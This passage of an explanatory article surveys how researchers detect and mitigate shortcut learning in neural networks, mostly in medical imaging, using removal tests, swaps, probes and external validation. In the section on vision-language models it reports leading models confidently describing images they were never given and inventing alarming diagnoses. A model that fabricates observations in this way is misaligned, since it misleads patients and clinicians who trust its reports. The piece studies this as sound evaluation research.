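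Failure on an altered input proves little without controls. One control is to make an irrelevant change of the same size and compare the two losses. It also helps to check which wrong answers the network gives. Yang's arithmetic network, for example, kept giving the planted value, which confusion alone would not explain.

The tester must also know the right answer for the altered input. This is easy when the tester changes a number in a sum. It is harder when the tester paints a tumour out of a scan, because the tumour may have displaced the tissue around it, and the rest of the image would then have to change too. A success can also mislead if developers have trained the network on the same kind of alteration.

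Removal tests go further and delete the evidence that a correct answer should depend on. If a model still answers questions about a scan without being given it, something other than the scan explains at least those answers. The proper baseline is the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer, not zero. If 80% of the questions have the answer "no", a model that always says "no" will score 80% with no medical knowledge. The next section covers what happened when researchers withheld images from medical models.

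How testers remove a cue also affects the size of the loss. In the top row of the table, the loss was 0.06 when the watermark was deleted from every photograph, but 0.13 when it was left on half of each class. If no photograph has a watermark, the cue can't affect the ranking, and the network can still rank dogs above cats. If half of each class has one, the cue pushes cats with a watermark above dogs without one. A small loss after deletion therefore doesn't show that a network made little use of the cue.

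A blank area can also reveal the label, as when a tester covers a tumour with a patch of the same shape. People also use "removal" to describe two different experiments. One tests the original network on what remains, which can show what that network needs. The other trains a new network on what remains, which shows only that the remainder predicts the label. The original network may never have used it.

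### Retraining with data withheld

The most direct way to find out whether a network's success depends on having seen a case is to train it again without that case. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted Feldman's memorisation score to text by measuring how accurately models predict a document's next words.

Training a separate model for every omitted document would be impractical, so they trained 400 small language models for each of three collections of about 2.1 million documents, giving each model a random quarter of the collection. About 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not, so they could score every document with the same 400 models. A text entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, while a formulaic report about stock options scored 0.04 because the collection contained many others like it.

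As with Feldman's original score, near-copies can hide memorisation. If a document has ten near-copies, a model trained without it has only a 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, chance of having trained on none of them. Scores were also low for the most difficult documents, such as badly formatted ones, because even models trained on them predicted them poorly.

To withhold every copy of a passage, researchers must first decide what counts as a copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them. With a stricter filter that also removed partly overlapping passages, the figure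 fell to about 1%.

Many of the passages that the model could still complete after their deletion had near-duplicates in the data or shared shorter runs of words with other texts. Others followed a simple pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. So an exact completion after deletion can mean either that related text remained in the data or that the model had learned the pattern. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the procedure with 1,000 passages and OLMo-2-1B, a language model with public training data. It combines this test with other experiments in one training run, so that each doesn't need its own.

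Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining. They take the probability that the model assigns to a passage's ending after its own beginning, and divide it by the average probability of the same ending after other beginnings drawn from the training data. A high ratio means the ending is tied to that particular beginning. On 50 passages, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the score from retraining. By this criterion, 55% to 90% of the passages that an ordinary test would label memorised in the largest LLaMA and OPT models are common text.

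However, a model may reproduce common text, such as a software licence, because it has seen thousands of copies rather than because it has learned a general rule. The text would score low under both methods, even though the model's success would depend on having seen it.

Withholding examples can also mislead in the other direction. A network trained without the only picture of a rare bird may fail to recognise the next one, but that doesn't show that it learns only by rote. Removing too many examples may leave too few to learn the rule from, as when Varma and colleagues' networks lost the ability to add. Removing single examples and retraining doesn't expose a shortcut, because the remaining examples contain the same cue. At hospital A, a developer would have to remove the link between markers and illness, for example by training on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients with markers.

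### Data that did not yet exist

In a prospective test, the developers stop changing the network, wait for new cases, and record its predictions before the answers are known. The exact answers cannot have leaked into the training data because the measurements had not yet been made, so nobody has to search the data for copies. If the network can search the web, the developers also have to keep published answers away from it.

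However, new cases may still closely resemble the old ones. Next month's patients at hospital A will still have markers, so the marker network will still score about 90%. A new protein may be a slight variation on an old one, and a new exam question may reuse last year's method. To rule out such overlap, researchers have to combine the prospective test with a measure of how similar the new cases are to the old ones, or with a change of source.

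External validation changes the source of the data by testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data, but it is still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large, broadly trained models to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%). An outside hospital may also share the training hospital's practices, so success there is better evidence if someone has checked that the suspected cue is related differently to the correct answer at that hospital.

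Failure on later data is also hard to interpret, because a hospital may buy new scanners, treat sicker patients or change its definition of a disease between training and testing. The decomposition above is useful again in these cases. Prospective test sets also tend to be small. If a network gets 17 of 20 new cases right, its score is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 62% to 97%.

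### Inspecting the mechanism

If researchers can read a network's procedure from its parameters, as they did with the network that added numbers as angles, they don't have to guess it from the network's answers. For most networks, they can so far read only part of the procedure. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some fact from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the fact but may not use it.

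*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise whether a fetal ultrasound image showed the head, abdomen, femur or thorax, which it did with 95.8% accuracy. The researchers then froze the network and trained a probe to identify the scanner model from the network's internal features. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, although nobody had trained the network to recognise scanners.

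The last layer of such a network calculates a score for each answer by multiplying its internal features z by a list of weights w and adding a constant:

score = w · z + b

Suppose z has just two numbers, one for anatomy and one for the scanner. If the weights for "head" are (1, 0), a probe can identify the scanner perfectly from the second number, but changing that number doesn't affect the score for "head". The weights for "head" and for the scanner are at right angles. In the real network, the weights for body parts were also nearly at right angles to those for scanners, which suggests that the classifier made little use of the scanner.

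To check the method, the researchers built a biased dataset in which most images of each body part came from one scanner. The two sets of weights were more aligned in networks trained on this dataset than in networks trained on a balanced one, where the alignment stayed near zero.

Alignment can still miss some uses of a cue. A network might store traces of the scanner in two places that vary partly independently. If the probe reads mainly one and the classifier uses the other, their weights will be at right angles even though the scanner influences the answer. The scanner could also have affected the anatomical features in earlier layers. A stronger test would be to change the internal trace and measure the effect on the output, which would show whether the output depends on that trace. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from their network, instead of only detecting them, for the same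 reason.

Attribution maps are a more popular way to check whether a network uses a feature. They colour each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to the network's answer, so a bright patch over a watermark looks like proof of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested five ways of making such maps on their cat and dog networks. If the maps reflected what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly for the networks trained on images where it appeared mostly on dogs.

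The importance maps highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been linked to the animal in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network.

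There is one legitimate reason for a map to highlight an uninformative watermark. A network that has often seen watermarks may need to detect them to subtract them from the animal behind. This could apply to the networks trained with watermarks on half of each class, but not to those trained without any. The experiments used artificial changes to photographs of two kinds of animal, so the numbers may differ for other images and methods.

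These results cast doubt on how people have interpreted earlier maps. In a well-known case from 2019, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network recognised horses by it. They may well have been right, since the watermark was more common in one class. But Clark and colleagues obtained the same kind of highlighting from networks that had no such shortcut, so the map alone could not have shown whether the network relied on the watermark. Moving the watermark from horses to cars, with suitable controls, could show this.

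## What have medical image models used in place of signs of disease?

Real X-rays also contain metal markers like the one at the invented hospital A. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. A network that recognises the token can use it to identify the hospital, which in some datasets is a strong predictor of disease.

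### Where the image came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility as cases of pneumonia.

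A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of test X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The token was an especially strong cue, but painting over it would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital. In an average NIH image, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 regions.

The pneumonia networks had these AUROCs (guessing gives 0.5):

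| Training data | New X-rays from the training source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled test X-rays, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones when tested separately. The pooled score can be higher than both because AUROC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, including patients from different hospitals. At the two hospitals' disease rates, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

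To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on pooled test | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
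| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on familiar sources, but all four unbalanced versions did worse in Indiana than the balanced one. Because the researchers changed little else, this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

A network whose score drops sharply at a new hospital can still be a better choice there than one whose score drops less. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals had the largest drop in Indiana, but it still scored higher there than either network trained on one hospital. Its score of 0.931 was a misleading forecast of its performance in Indiana, though it may also have learned more about pneumonia from the larger dataset. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the ranking of the three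 networks there is uncertain.

Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department to help predict it.

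### COVID-19 data from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained models on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from publication figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The network did well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

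Attribution maps highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders, as well as the lungs. Such maps are weak evidence on their own, so DeGrave and colleagues altered the images. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million, and divided the odds in the positive one by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

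They also checked whether the networks' complexity or a concept shift could explain the loss. Simpler networks lost just as much. A concept shift was possible because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

A second training set, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, produced a similar gap, so taking all the images from one region was not enough to prevent it.

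Some cues can also remain useful at a new hospital. In both datasets, networks could predict the patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it and still pass external validation. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much each of these cues contributed.

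*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports a more extreme failure. Researchers trained a network to separate COVID-19 X-rays from one collection of healthy X-rays, then tested it with a different healthy collection. It caught 96% of the COVID-19 cases but also labelled practically all the healthy people as infected. A rule such as "COVID-19 unless the image looks like the healthy collection from training" would give this result.

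Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 image collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other cues.

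### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A shortcut can also come from treatment. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who already have a drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the patients whose pneumothorax the network had missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

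Untreated patients most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. But 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. If a network had an AUROC of 0.94 on these and ranked the pneumothoraces without drains no better than chance, its overall AUROC would still be about 0.85.

This loss is the difference between two groups in one test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test the network at another hospital, and doing so might not have exposed the problem, because other hospitals use drains too. The gap alone also doesn't show how much the network relied on the drain, since treated and untreated cases may differ in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. Erasing drains from the images, with suitable controls, would test this reliance directly.

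Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where a single label covers several kinds of case and nobody has recorded which is which. A network can do worse on one kind without relying on a shortcut. One that caught 98.1% of hip fractures caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of a less common type, but these may be harder to see or too rare in the training data.

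Doctors can look for such groups by labelling more subtypes in advance or by studying the errors, but both take a lot of expert time. Grouping the images automatically by the network's internal features and comparing error rates takes less. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, against 17% in the high-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method separated the known subtypes poorly. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods may fail because training tends to remove variations that do not help with the task, so the network's features may no longer contain the difference that someone is looking for. Sorting patients by age, sex or other recorded attributes can also miss the group if the problem lies in an unrecorded property of the image.

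### Predicting beer and beans from knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. They chose a task where success would not be mistaken for a medical discovery. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection of more than 25,000 images. The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

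ZME Science reported these figures as accuracies of 73% and 63%, but the paper's abstract gives them as areas under the curve, or AUROCs. Unlike an AUROC, accuracy depends on how common each answer is. If 73% of the patients avoided beer, a program that always answered "avoids beer" would be 73% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

The clinic alone could produce such a score. Suppose two clinics supply the same number of patients, and 70% of patients avoid beer at the first but only 30% at the second. If each patient who avoids beer is paired with each patient who doesn't, a network that recognises only the clinic will rank 49% of the pairs correctly and tie on another 42%. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of 0.70.

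In an earlier study of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed significantly between centres. According to ZME Science, clues to the centre included where the labels were placed and the blacked-out areas that hide patients' details. Networks could also identify the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the patient's sex and race. ZME Science gives scores above 90% for sex, race and centre, though it may have mislabelled these as accuracies too.

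Hill and colleagues link the beer and bean predictions to a combination of several such variables, and report that image processing could not simply remove these variables. Hill explains in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* that when the researchers blocked one cue, the network learned another it had previously ignored. Networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

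The result does not show how much each variable contributed. In a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers warn that a network's ability to learn a variable does not prove that it uses the variable for another task. Some of the signal could also come from the patients, since beer drinking may go with sex or other traits that affect the knee. Still, if a network can predict diet from knee images with a score of 0.73, a similar score for a new medical trait is weak evidence that the trait itself shows in the image.

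### Answering without the image

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and reply in text. They can use the wording of the question or any notes about the patient as a shortcut.

*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) tested four multimodal models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, on 1,014 medical cases. The models were more accurate when they received more informative text, but such text did not improve people's performance at interpreting the images. Benefiting from text is not itself a fault, since using a patient's history is sensible in medicine. It is more worrying that even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis greatly reduced the models' accuracy on cases they could previously answer from the image alone.

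Models may also answer when there is no image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and gave them to models without the images. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload, a user could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis and no error message.

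Asadi and colleagues got their most striking result on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model that could not process images on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

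The text must therefore contain many clues to the right answers. Wrong options may be implausible, some findings are much more common than others, and questions written with the help of a language model may follow patterns that people don't notice. Unlike the radiologists, the small model had been trained on questions from this benchmark. Its success shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without reading X-rays, but not that any other model did so.

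Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of their accuracy four leading models kept on six benchmarks when the images were missing. The models kept 70% to 80% on average. Even a model that relies entirely on images can keep a large share of its accuracy by guessing. If it gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with the images and guesses without them, it will get about 50% right, which is 71% of its original accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper, the results for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, suggest that it kept less than half of its accuracy. It answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images, against 69% with them.

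GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Developers often use such guesses to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some. The researchers suspect that the model works differently when it is not told, but they did not study its internal workings.

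Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. For three models, this left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Much of that fall may come from how the questions were selected. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on about 49% of the questions, and the cleaning would remove all of those. On the remaining questions, the text led every model to a wrong answer, which can push accuracy below the 20% expected from guessing, as it did here. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare those three models with one another.

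### Swapping the image

Removing an image also changes the task, so a model may fall back on a default answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave three multimodal models random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray. Whenever the models answered a question about whether a finding was present, they answered "no", so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct.

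Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also repeated the same question with another patient's X-ray. They audited eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. When a system correctly answered a question about a finding, they replaced the X-ray with one that had the same correct answer and then, separately, with one that had the opposite answer. A perfect system would keep all its answers after the first replacement and change them all after the second.

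| System | Accuracy | Answers kept, same-label swap | Answers kept, opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 51.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 46.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 85.0% |
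| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 100% | 100% |

The first four systems use the image, since they changed their answers much more often when the correct answer changed than when it stayed the same. But they still kept about half of the answers they should have changed. One of the four is an ordinary image classifier that receives no text, so reliance on the question cannot explain its failures. It may just be poor at recognising some findings. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed.

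The text-only MedGemma scored 55.3%, beating two multimodal models, though always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%. It declined to answer 251 questions, and counting those as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%. On a group of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always said "yes". A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on this measure. On the questions that require the image, the text-only MedGemma's balanced accuracy was 53.0% and Gemma's was 63.4%.

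A model that passes the swap test may not be using signs of disease. The replacement X-rays match only on the answer to the question, so an X-ray with a pneumothorax will often also show a chest drain. A model that relied on the drain would then change its answer when the correct answer changed.

Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region of each X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal models that used the image, while covering a patch of the same size in a corner changed 3.0% to 9.8%. When two radiologists took the same test, covering the marked region changed 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, because the rest of the X-ray often contains real evidence of disease. The marked regions were also imperfect, and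 when two radiologists checked 120 of them, one judged 58 accurate and the other 47.

The radiologists were still clearly better at the task itself. On 200 X-rays, half of them with the finding, two of the radiologists were right 86.0% and 82.0% of the time, while the systems were right 50.0% to 73.0% of the time. All eight systems have openly available weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

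Image swaps can also be used to train a model. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, rewarded a model for right answers and gave it an extra reward if its answer changed when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. On 400 medical questions, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. The share of cases where the model was wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%.

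It is less clear that the model came to depend more on the image. Its accuracy with no image rose even more, from 34.5% to 50.8%, and it gave the same answer to real and scrambled images 70% of the time, up from 52%. The advantage of real images over scrambled ones grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but that could be chance. Zafar and colleagues also acknowledge that their training and test benchmarks overlap, which could explain part of the gain.

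### What mitigation achieves

If developers know the unwanted cue, the simplest remedy is to break its link with the disease in the training data. At hospital A, only 50 sick patients had no marker, and only 50 healthy patients had one. Showing the network each image from these two small groups nine times would make all four groups count equally, so the marker would no longer predict the disease. But the network would still have only 50 different examples of each rare combination and might memorise them.

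*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared this rebalancing with methods that change the network. The tests used handwritten digits, eye scans and chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the unwanted cue was the patient's sex.

One group of methods splits the network's internal features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the cue. Training then minimises

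prediction error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The aim is to keep information about the cue out of z₁, which alone determines the diagnosis. An adversarial method trains a second classifier to recover the cue from the features, and trains the network to make that classifier fail.

These methods improved classification when the cue and the disease were strongly correlated in training. Combining rebalancing with a change to the network gave the best results, and was more robust than rebalancing alone while using a similar amount of computation. Müller and Berens also found that the methods differed in how well they separated features of the cue from features of the disease, and that these differences did not show up in the classification scores.

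All of this requires someone to have identified the cue and recorded it for the training images. In the knee study, blocking one cue left others for the network to learn. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly points out that methods for protecting the subgroup on which a model performs worst typically assume that developers can already define the groups.

The remedies also require examples that break the pattern. In the first COVID-19 dataset, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis were therefore empty, so there were no examples of them to repeat. A penalty that removed all information about the source would also have removed all information about the diagnosis, so the only real remedy is to collect different data.

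### Models that worked at other hospitals

The balanced training set of Zech and colleagues also shows how rebalancing affects performance at a new hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. Of the five versions of the network, this one scored lowest on the training hospitals and highest in Indiana, so a developer who chose by the score on the training hospitals would have rejected it.

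The networks trained at the NIH alone and at Mount Sinai alone also showed no significant drop in performance in Indiana, although each did worse at the other large hospital. The Indiana test included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop. The balanced network's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.645 to 0.819.

Zech and colleagues cite better results for photographs of the retina. Daniel Ting and colleagues tested networks that detect eye disease at several outside hospital systems, where the AUROCs ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. Agreement with human experts on individual images varied more, from 65.8% to 91.2%. These networks learned something that works beyond the hospitals where they trained, but how well it works varies between hospital systems.

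A network that scores well at many hospitals may still be of little use to a doctor. Zech and colleagues point out that portable scanners could be associated with pneumonia at every hospital, because the patients who need them are usually sicker. A network that relied on scanner type might pass every external test while adding little to what the doctor who ordered the scan already knew. Zech and colleagues therefore recommend prospective tests at a variety of hospitals to measure whether the network makes doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

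## Do medical images hold real information that doctors do not see?

The prediction of beer drinking from knee X-rays is not a plausible medical discovery, but other surprising predictions are harder to dismiss. Networks have predicted patients' sex from photographs of the retina, pain from knee X-rays, and race from several kinds of scan. In each case the signal could come from the patient's body, from the way staff took and processed the image, or from both.

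### Sex in retinal photographs

The retina is the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on such photographs from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British research study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 on new patients from both sources.

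The network could infer sex from the camera only if clinics photographed men and women differently, and the EyePACS clinics used several makes of camera. But both sources had also supplied training photographs, so the test was not external validation. Later networks did less well on harder tests. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on UK Biobank photographs. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*.

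Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, predicted sex in a mixed population of eye patients with an AUROC of 0.80 from photographs. The AUROC was 0.90 from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. If a very different instrument also captures a difference between the sexes, a quirk of retinal cameras can't be the whole explanation.

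Some of the differences between men's and women's retinas can be measured. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's optic discs are more oval than men's and that one of their main retinal arteries runs closer to the centre of the retina. A simple statistical model using measurements of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. This is well below the networks' 0.97, so the networks probably use other features too.

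Some of those other features may be specific to the dataset rather than true of eyes in general. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to change one feature at a time and recorded how a classifier's output changed. Making the blood vessels beneath the retina more visible raised the predicted probability that the patient was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, so their panel of experts suspected a peculiarity of the dataset, such as a difference in short-sightedness between its men and women.

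Doctors can also learn to tell sex from retinal photographs. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues asked 26 ophthalmologists to try. They did no better than chance or a group of non-experts, but improved significantly after training on features that the researchers had found with a network. People could learn to spot a visible artefact in the same way, so the measurements of discs and arteries are better evidence that the signal comes from the body.

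### Heart risk in retinal photographs

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict who would have a major heart event, such as a heart attack, within five years. They compared it with ordinary risk factors and with SCORE, a European risk calculator:

| Information used | AUROC for heart events |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Retinal photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, blood pressure, body-mass index, sex and smoking | 0.72 |
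| Those five factors and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

The networks estimated a patient's age to within 3.3 years on average and partly predicted blood pressure and smoking. A network could therefore score about 0.70 by estimating these familiar risk factors, without detecting anything else about the heart. Adding the photograph to SCORE made no measurable difference. But only 105 patients in the test had a heart event, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

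The photograph might still help when other information is missing. Poplin and colleagues cite an American registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data needed to calculate their ten-year risk, mostly because cholesterol results were missing.

Some of these predictions have a plausible basis in the body. The generator that Lang and colleagues used linked narrower arteries to high blood pressure and wider veins to smoking, as earlier studies had. The same method exposed a confounder in photographs of the outside of the eye. Adding eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low levels of haemoglobin, the blood protein that carries oxygen. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who may also be more likely to wear eyeliner.

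Several later teams have built models that estimate heart risk from retinal images. *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases* (2025) lists one, RETI-CVD, which its developers validated with UK Biobank data. In 2026, *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* still called for research to establish a causal relationship between image features and heart disease.

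### Pain in knee X-rays

Doctors grade knee X-rays for visible damage, but patients with the same grade can report very different amounts of pain. Pierson and colleagues (2021) used networks to predict the pain patients experienced. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. If the networks detected damage that standard grades miss, some of the unexplained pain would have a cause in the joint.

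However, the beer study found that networks can also identify race and the clinical centre from knee X-rays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black and White patients with the same grade report average pain of 40 and 30 out of 100. A network that recognised only race would predict 40 for every Black patient and 30 for every White patient. Its predictions would account for the whole gap in average pain without using any information about joint damage.

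That network would give everyone in a group the same prediction, so it could not tell patients in more pain from those in less. So accurate predictions within each group would be better evidence of joint damage than a smaller gap between groups. The comparison should also involve patients of similar age, sex and weight from the same clinic, because these factors could affect both the image and the pain.

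### Race in several kinds of scan

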